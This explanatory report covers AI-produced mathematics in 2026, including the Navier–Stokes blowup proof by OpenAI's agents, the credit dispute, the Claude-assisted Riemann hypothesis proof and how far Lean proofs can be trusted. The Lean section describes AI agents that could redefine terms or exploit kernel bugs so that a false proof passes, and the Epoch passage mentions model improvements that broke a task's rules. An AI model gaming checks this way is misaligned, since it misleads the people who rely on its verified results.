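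The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. In a common form they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f,  ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is an outside force. The term Δu represents viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out motion. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed.

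Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can break down in finite time, with its speed growing without limit. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so a breakdown would mean the Navier–Stokes equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that generalised solutions exist, but not that they stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

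The institute's formulation has four versions, and proving any one of them solves the problem. In versions A and B, smooth flows never break down when no outside force acts on them. In versions C and D, flows can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. The two pairs aren't strict opposites, because flows might stay smooth without an outside force but break down under a smooth one.

OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their construction, a smooth force sets a fluid in motion from rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin thread, which spins faster as it shrinks.

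*A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives formulas that show how the speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite. The blowup occurs at t = 1. With λ = √(1 − t), the core of the vortex has a radius proportional to λ, a length proportional to λ^(1 − δ) and a speed proportional to λ^(−1 − δ), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. The core's kinetic energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed, and therefore to λ^(1 − 3δ). When the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times thinner and slightly more than ten times faster, but its energy falls almost tenfold.

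The harder part is keeping the force smooth. On its own, a vortex like this would satisfy the equations only under a force that also grows without limit. The proof therefore adds rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow. Their average effect cancels the part of the force that would blow up, leaving a smooth force.

### From launch to proof

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. They launched agents on all the open ones and a few other important problems.

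The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Staff divided them into groups of different sizes, and agents could exchange messages within their group. Some groups received versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D.

Staff also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and proved that Euler flows can break down even without an outside force. This surprised OpenAI's staff, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave those agents the Euler solution in their prompts. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.

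OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Staff later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into prompts for the other groups. OpenAI's Dan Roberts compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). The group that found the proof had received such prompts.

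The agents reached the proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT‑6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean and verify it. OpenAI published both versions on 8 September. The written proof is 166 pages long, according to the reference list in Lei and Ren's *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026).

### How large the effort was

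TechSpot says OpenAI ran at most 10,000 agents. But according to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents were running at the same time in just the group that solved Navier–Stokes. OpenAI gives no total for all the groups, so the whole effort may have used more.

The figures for messages and tokens are available both for this problem and for everything OpenAI attempted:

| | Navier–Stokes | All problems |
|---|---|---|
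| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | about 130 billion | about 300 billion |
| Output tokens per message | about 48,000 | about 61,000 |

A total of 130 billion tokens over 88 hours averages about 410,000 tokens a second. It is more than 900 times the number of tokens the 16 agents in Carlini's project wrote to produce a C compiler.

The true rate probably varied widely. If the Euler group started at the first launch, staff could not have moved the other agents to Navier–Stokes until about hour 50, which left at most 38 hours. If the agents had written all 130 billion tokens in that time, they would have averaged about 950,000 a second.

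The agents averaged 48,000 tokens per message sent, roughly the length of a short novel, so they seem to have done long stretches of work between messages. They can't have read everything the others sent. Even at 100 tokens each, 2.7 million messages would fill a million-token context window 270 times. Most messages must have gone to a small part of the team, or reached the rest only as summaries.

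### What people contributed

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. According to OpenAI, that direction was substantial. People chose the problems and the versions, added Euler as a stepping stone, recognised what its solution made possible, moved the agents accordingly, and decided when groups should share ideas. OpenAI says later prompts drew on the agents' intermediate results, which suggests people supplied strategy more than mathematics.

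OpenAI's announcement leaves out much that an outsider would need to judge the method. It doesn't explain how the agents within a group divided the work, or whether they had separate roles for proving and checking. It also doesn't say how many staff, prompts or groups were involved, or how many wrong proofs the agents produced. Its token figures include what the agents wrote but not what they read.

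The run also can't show how much team size mattered. The Navier–Stokes group was about a hundred times as large as the Euler group, but it also had the Euler solution, ideas from other groups and, by the end, a better model. OpenAI reports no run in which a smaller team had the same advantages, so a few hundred agents might have been enough.

### The dispute over priority

The rumour that prompted the run was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They were collaborating privately on the breakdown of fluid equations and had used AI models heavily for most of a year. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that they used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

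The pair started from a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had looked for breakdowns caused by an outside force. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force out of the problem because they expect it to make no difference. Progress was slow until 15 August, when the pair proved that Euler flows can break down under a smooth force. They published this proof, along with results on two simpler equations, shortly before OpenAI's announcement. They had wanted to spend more time making the AI-generated proofs readable.

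On 3 September, while the agents were still running, Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that he and Alpöge had work they would soon publish. On 6 September he spoke to OpenAI staff, who told him about the Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster reports that he asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt, and that the company eventually agreed it had done so after receiving information about the pair's work. He also asked about their Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data. He asked again whether the model had been trained on the sessions and, he says, got no answer.

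OpenAI offered to coordinate the announcements, or to let Buckmaster write the paper about its result. Alpöge would not have been a co-author, which Willison attributes to OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic. Buckmaster declined. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and that he is not accusing anyone.

OpenAI says it contacted the pair on 6 September to offer a joint release and recognise their priority, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It acknowledges that they were first to prove the forced Euler result. It also says that none of its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. OpenAI considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

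### How the proofs differ

In September the two sides had proved different theorems. Unlike OpenAI's Euler flow, Alpöge and Buckmaster's needs an outside force. OpenAI had also solved Navier–Stokes, for which the pair had no proof.

The methods have something in common. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains that the pair's approach starts with a smooth flow under a smooth force. Shortly before the breakdown, it adds a small, rapidly oscillating correction, chosen so that the new flow needs very little extra force. Repeating this with ever faster oscillations makes the flow break down in the limit, while the total force remains smooth. Tao thought the method would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes.

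OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also uses rapid oscillations to keep the force smooth. But the underlying vortex in that proof already breaks down without the oscillations, while in the method Tao describes, the accumulated corrections cause the breakdown. The two approaches are therefore only partly similar, and the similarity could come from the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as easily as from private drafts.

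Alpöge and Buckmaster have since proved, again with heavy use of AI, that Navier–Stokes flows can break down even when no external force acts on the fluid, and they formalised the proof in Lean. Tao (2026) reported both on 20 November in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

### How independent was the discovery?

The dispute weakens the claim that the agents discovered the proof on their own, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first described the run as needing very little human input, but that a different account emerged during the calls. OpenAI's published account confirms that people steered the agents throughout. The manuscript names only OpenAI as its author. An anonymous Belgian researcher complains in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026)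 that this makes it impossible to separate the contributions of staff, agents and earlier mathematicians.

The rumour may have helped too, even if it contained no mathematics. News that someone has succeeded gives others a reason to keep spending after many failed attempts. Willison compares this to computer security, where the rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone's agents to find it. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of the Euler result. But it also says the rumour led it to believe the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and it doesn't say when it came to believe this.

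A hint about the outside force would have been more valuable, since so few experts were looking there. But the agents didn't need one, because versions C and D of the problem mention the force explicitly, and OpenAI gave every version to some of its groups.

Whether OpenAI trained its model on the pair's data is the hardest point to settle. Their Euler proof existed on 15 August and training began on 28 August, so the dates don't rule it out. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) notes that there is no evidence that their private work trained the model. Nobody outside OpenAI can check, because the model and its training data are private. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

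The unforced Euler proof is better evidence of independent discovery than the more famous Navier–Stokes result. Alpöge and Buckmaster had not proved the Euler theorem, so the agents couldn't have taken a finished proof from them. For Navier–Stokes, too, the agents had to produce a long argument that nobody is known to have written before. But they had published ideas to build on, and people chose where to direct the effort, so the achievement is more modest than producing a proof from the problem statement alone.

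### Outside mathematicians and the Clay Institute

A formal proof of this size does little to help people understand why the result is true. Tao considers that understanding the main goal and solving the problem only a proxy for it.

Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren, mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai, have done much of this work. They began with a readable exposition in two parts. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), they call OpenAI's result "a major advance" and claim no original contribution. Part I covers only the construction of the vortex, but at around 180 pages it is longer than OpenAI's whole manuscript.

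On 27 November Lei and Ren published a complete proof that can be read without the original. They kept two of OpenAI's main ideas but simplified both the vortex and the pulses. OpenAI's construction corrects the flow in repeated cycles, each leaving a smaller error for the next. Lei and Ren instead solve for the corrections together within each small range of scales. They also removed three stages from the construction of the vortex. Rebuilding a proof in a simpler form requires understanding it well, so their version is stronger support than a referee's approval would be.

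The Clay Mathematics Institute has been more cautious. On 11 September, it said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem "has apparently been settled". In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, it said it was following how mathematicians' understanding develops, and defended the unhurried pace of its evaluation. It has not announced an award.

The prize rules require publication in a refereed journal or an equivalent, a wait of at least two years and broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The institute therefore can't award the prize for this proof before September 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. Another rule, quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), lets the institute recognise earlier published insights that a solution crucially depends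 on, and recommend that their authors share the award. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could be candidates.

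## Open problems solved in mathematics and computer science

A series of results on famous open problems began in May 2026 and includes the Navier–Stokes proof. A similar announcement in October 2025 had ended in embarrassment.

### From finding papers to finding proofs

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that its model had solved ten problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Binder (2026) explains in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that few people knew of these solutions because the problems were so obscure. Two months later, some of the solutions to Erdős problems from Google DeepMind's Aletheia also turned out to have been published already, but five still appeared to be new after a long search of the literature.

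The unit distance problem, which was far better known, asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives almost 2n, and finer grids give slightly more. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would stay below n¹·⁰¹ once n was large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture by constructing ever larger sets of points that exceed the limit for some exponent above 1.

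Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this proof the first historically significant one from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques solved other important problems, and within weeks human mathematicians had substantially improved the result. The Decoder reported in May that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

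By July, work with Anthropic's Fable model had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map scales area or volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if a map defined by polynomials has a nonzero constant determinant, another polynomial map undoes it. For example, the map (x, y) → (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and (x, y) → (x − y², y) undoes it. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in every higher dimension, because a map can leave the extra coordinates unchanged. It doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

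On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more advances by an unreleased model called Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. Later that month Claude made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, but did not prove the hypothesis itself (Howlett, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*).

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all produced by an internal model. The company says most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which reasons at length before it answers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that this is very roughly 1 to 20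 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes group wrote at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues gave this breakdown of the 372 problems:

| | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in full | 63% | 234 |
| Special cases solved | 27% | 100 |
| Complete Lean proof | 42% | 156 |
| Settled by a counterexample | 21% | 78 |

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published results on about 9% of them and full solutions to about 6%. The three-hour average covers only the published results. If the model spent as long on each failure, it spent about 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each problem with a published result.

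By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. A month later, the number withdrawn was still three. All three had a sign error, and none came with Lean code. It is encouraging that so few of the 722 papers have been withdrawn, though this may be partly because few people have read most of them closely. The number of results has grown slightly. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine counted 377 in November.

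Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement but don't explain the gap. A different choice of problems could account for all of it. Suppose the model solves 45% of 500 fairly approachable problems and 4% of 3,500 harder ones. It then solves 365 of the 4,000, or about 9%, with no change in its ability. Neither percentage is therefore very informative about the model without the list of problems. The rate also depends on how many attempts each problem gets and whether special cases count as success.

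OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but for most results they can't repeat the run or see which approaches failed.

The best-known result concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all of the function's zeros, except a known set of "trivial" ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The farther the zeros can lie from that line, the less regular the primes can be. Before October, mathematicians knew that these real parts were between 0 and 1 but could rule out only a thin, narrowing region at each edge. A 199-page paper in the release proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

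As a result, the number of primes up to x differs from its predicted value by at most about x^(7/8). Under the full Riemann hypothesis, the limit is about x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, ignoring factors that grow more slowly. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours.

Another paper addresses a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The 62-page paper relies on two other new results from the release, so an error in either would leave a gap in the proof.

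### What a Lean proof guarantees

A formal proof is one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* does this checking. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

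That leaves several ways to misread the phrase "checked in Lean". In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the original one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

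Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem. A careless version in Lean might be that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The opposite error is more dangerous, because it can make a hard conjecture trivially true.

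Such errors are easy to find in a short statement. The statement of OpenAI's result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, whose contents are checked by human experts. But the company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. Buzzard thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem from them.

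Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers only part of the paper. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that come with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, having described the code only as accompanying the papers. (These 290 theorems are not directly comparable with the 42% of problems above, because many problems have more than one paper.)

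Long proofs can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. The company then provided one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The third and fourth questions matter more now that AI agents write the proofs. A program called Comparator catches redefined terms by comparing the proved theorem with a separate copy of the statement. An agent could instead exploit a bug in the kernel. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that discoveries of bugs in the kernel and other checkers spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. Breitner has not yet seen an agent exploit such a bug without being asked to. As a precaution, users run several independently written checkers on the same proof. One of them, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a formal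 proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent.

Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody has yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have failed.

However, a Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof published with it is correct. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but readers who want to rely on the written argument have to check it separately. This is another reason Lei and Ren's simplified proof is useful.

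### Yang–Mills theory and matrix multiplication

On 26 October OpenAI released a model's computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense in four-dimensional spacetime. Physicists had calculated with such theories for decades without a proof of this.

Proving that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. The mass gap problem was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026). Douglas, Gross and colleagues write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the existence proof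 but found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on.

OpenAI also settled which power of n describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices must grow. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3, for the school method, to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better. Outside researchers have since found their own proofs of the faster method, and the model formalised the exponent in Lean, as Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026).

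When n doubles, the school method needs eight times as many operations, and a method with an exponent of 9/4 needs about 4.8 times as many. The exponent ignores constant factors, which can be enormous, so the result doesn't mean computers will multiply matrices of ordinary size faster.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had worked with Tristan Buckmaster on fluid equations, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It also covers the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, …. Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof consists of 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier,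 2026).

Volunteers answered Buzzard's four questions within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities express "full confidence" in the proof. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis long before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several checkers accepted the proof. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

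On 25 November, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a rewritten version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that the new version proves the same theorems and, like the original, passed every check.

The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument counts how many times a polynomial vanishes at a point. For example, (x − 2)³ vanishes three times at x = 2. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated vanishing, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that carry information from one highly symmetrical mathematical structure to another. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion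 that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over primes up to X.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces passages of the note in which Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge proposed combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and identified where to look for an analogue. From then on, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. This process was very different from the single prompts of the October release. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine describes months of repeated, expert-guided work, but the note's timeline for the proof is shorter, from 6 October to 16 November. That timeline starts with a result from OpenAI's release, so the proof seems to draw partly on a rival company's model too.

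Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account is good evidence that guidance helped, but one guided run can't show that an unguided one would have failed. OpenAI's model had already excluded a quarter of the region where zeros might lie, and no one has reported that it had a comparable human partner.

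### An answer in half an hour

Some hard problems need only a short run. On 16 October Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had solved a 26-year-old cryptography puzzle in under half an hour. Widely used American standards for encryption and digital signatures rely on elliptic curves generated from "seed" numbers. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining their origin, and some people suspected it had chosen them to create a secret weakness.

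An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from a joke phrase, so people spent years guessing phrases. Claude found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, which makes a deliberate weakness in the curves much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result and reported it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

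This puzzle suited a short run because anyone with the right idea could test it almost at once. A clock that counts in seconds gives only about 32 million possible starting values per year, and a computer can try them all in minutes. A seed is so long that a wrong method would practically never reproduce it by chance. The hard part was thinking of the right generator. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis also needs the right idea, but Claude still had to write a very long argument once it had that idea.

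### A third of the most-studied problems

To measure how unusual these successes are, Binder ranked open problems by how often their names appear in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical literature. By 2 December, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in about six months, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and 2008.

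| Rank | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved since May 2026 | Increase in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Historically, mathematicians solved about 1% of these problems a year. The 95 solved since May are almost a third of the top 300, which Binder estimates is more than 25 years of normal progress.

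Famous problems seem to have been solved at least as often as others. The top ten were solved at the highest rate, though with only ten problems this may be luck, or companies may have spent more on them. The October release fits this pattern, with results on 90 of the 500 problems in an AI-made list of the most important open problems. If OpenAI posed all 500, the model got results on 18% of them, compared with 8% of the other problems it was given.

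Binder's ranking measures how much mathematicians write about a problem, which can differ from how hard or important it is. A question with a memorable name and many partial results will rank above a deeper one that few people know how to approach. The ranking also misses problems without a standard name. But it uses the same method for both periods, so these weaknesses are unlikely to explain a fiftyfold increase. Errors in the proofs are unlikely to explain it either. If a quarter of the 32 proofs were wrong, the remaining 24 would still be six times the previous record for a full year.

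### Do models mainly find counterexamples?

In August 2026 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked in a blog post what sort of mathematics language models are good at. Some people suspected it was finding counterexamples, which was reasonable at the time because the unit distance and Jacobian results each disproved a conjecture with a construction. Constructions are often quick to check, so a model can try many.

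The results since then don't support it. Binder found that explicit counterexamples make up about a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the problems that people solved over the past decade. Disproofs of every kind make up about a third of both groups. Leech and colleagues report 21% for the October release, almost the same as Binder's figure for explicit counterexamples, though the two sets of problems overlap.

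These shares don't quite settle whether counterexamples are easier for a model, because nobody knows how many of the unsolved conjectures are false. If 400 of the 4,000 conjectures OpenAI posed were false, the 78 counterexamples would be a success rate of almost 20% on the false ones, against about 8% for the other 294 results on the 3,600 true ones. The comparison with people is more informative, since people worked on much the same kinds of problem and relied on counterexamples at least as often. The proofs for Yang–Mills theory, matrix multiplication and the Riemann hypothesis also show that models can do more than disprove conjectures.

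### Originality

Mathematicians disagree about how original these proofs are, partly because some are judging the theorem and others the method. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who proved the October theorem on the zeta function would get "an instant Fields Medal". Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much" on the originality of the paper's method. The paper introduces a new way of sieving numbers but describes its main contribution as making two existing techniques work together.

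Several of the other proofs, including the unit distance construction, also combine known ideas from separate fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people could know all of that well enough to use it. Much of human mathematics also combines known ideas, so this is a weak reason to call the work unoriginal. Marcus doubts that the Riemann proof is technically innovative, noting that nobody had drawn general lessons from it. But Marcus wrote two days after its release, when nobody could yet explain the whole argument.

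### Readability

According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge has said that a written version of the Riemann proof runs to about 60,000 pages, and admitted that the figure of more than 250,000 in Alpöge's earlier note was a joke. Rubinstein has used three AI models to draft a 265-page guide, which so far reduces the proof to thirteen statements that it does not prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to explain the ideas in their own terms.

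Simplifying the proof of another result from the October release took weeks. The result rules out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of certain L-functions with a real part very close to 1. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Ben Green of the University of Oxford obtained a much simpler proof in conversation with OpenAI's Astra, and that the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto shortened it to three pages. Bryce Kerr, who assembled another version, generally asks a model for the main ideas of an AI paper rather than reading it directly, then tries to fill in the details and goes back with questions when stuck. A long, unreadable first proof can therefore be replaced by a readable one later, at least when a short argument exists.

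Lean code can be hard to use as well. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

### Credit and access

Green says the simplified proof involved "no human originality". The Yang–Mills committee, by contrast, complained that human work had not received proper credit. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades trying to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, found the AI proof "quite emotional", more so than the more famous result on the zeta function.

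The pace also affects people with unfinished work. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

More than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. An independent advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped to assemble, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish the October results but rejected that request. It says it has to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to develop tools for the field, and that it is working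 towards releasing the model responsibly.

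## Research and judgement without a quick check

Unlike most research questions, the mathematics problems that models solved had already been stated exactly and had answers that a computer or a patient reader could check. A team looking for a better way to train a language model, for example, starts with a loose aim, has to decide what would count as progress, and may need weeks of experiments to find out whether an idea works. In 2026 several groups tested models on this kind of work, and the models did much worse.

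### Why skill at checkable problems may not carry over

During R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, a program could score every attempt. Research papers have to be scored by reviewers, who often disagree, so training on their verdicts would often reward luck. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and repeating the process would have reversed about half of the acceptances. Both figures are consistent with each committee accepting about a quarter of the papers. Committees that chose a quarter at random would disagree on 37.5% of the papers (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), so the real ones did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

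Research feedback also takes a lot of computing time. In the Epoch AI test described below, each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) for a single project. If each of R1-Zero's training attempts used that much, its 16 attempts at each question would take 48,000 GPU-hours, and all 5.3 million of its attempts would take about 16 billion. Developers can train on smaller experiments, but the model then learns what works at a small scale, which may not work at a large one.

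Finally, researchers have to choose the question. OpenAI's staff gave their model a list of about 4,000 mathematical problems for the October release, but most research has no such list. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which solved some hard software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

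*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers borderline or better for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions. People still had some influence, because the kind of research the agent did depended on the one or two sentences that set its research area.

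### Inventing a training method

Epoch's InnovationEval tests whether a model can discover something comparable to a recent human innovation it has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first version. The human innovation was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT‑5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. They had no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

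Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar running times and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. For example, if the baseline scored 60 and SDPO scored 70, Sol's method would score 61.5. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. According to Owen's longer report, Fable 5 reached 2%, which is practically no improvement.

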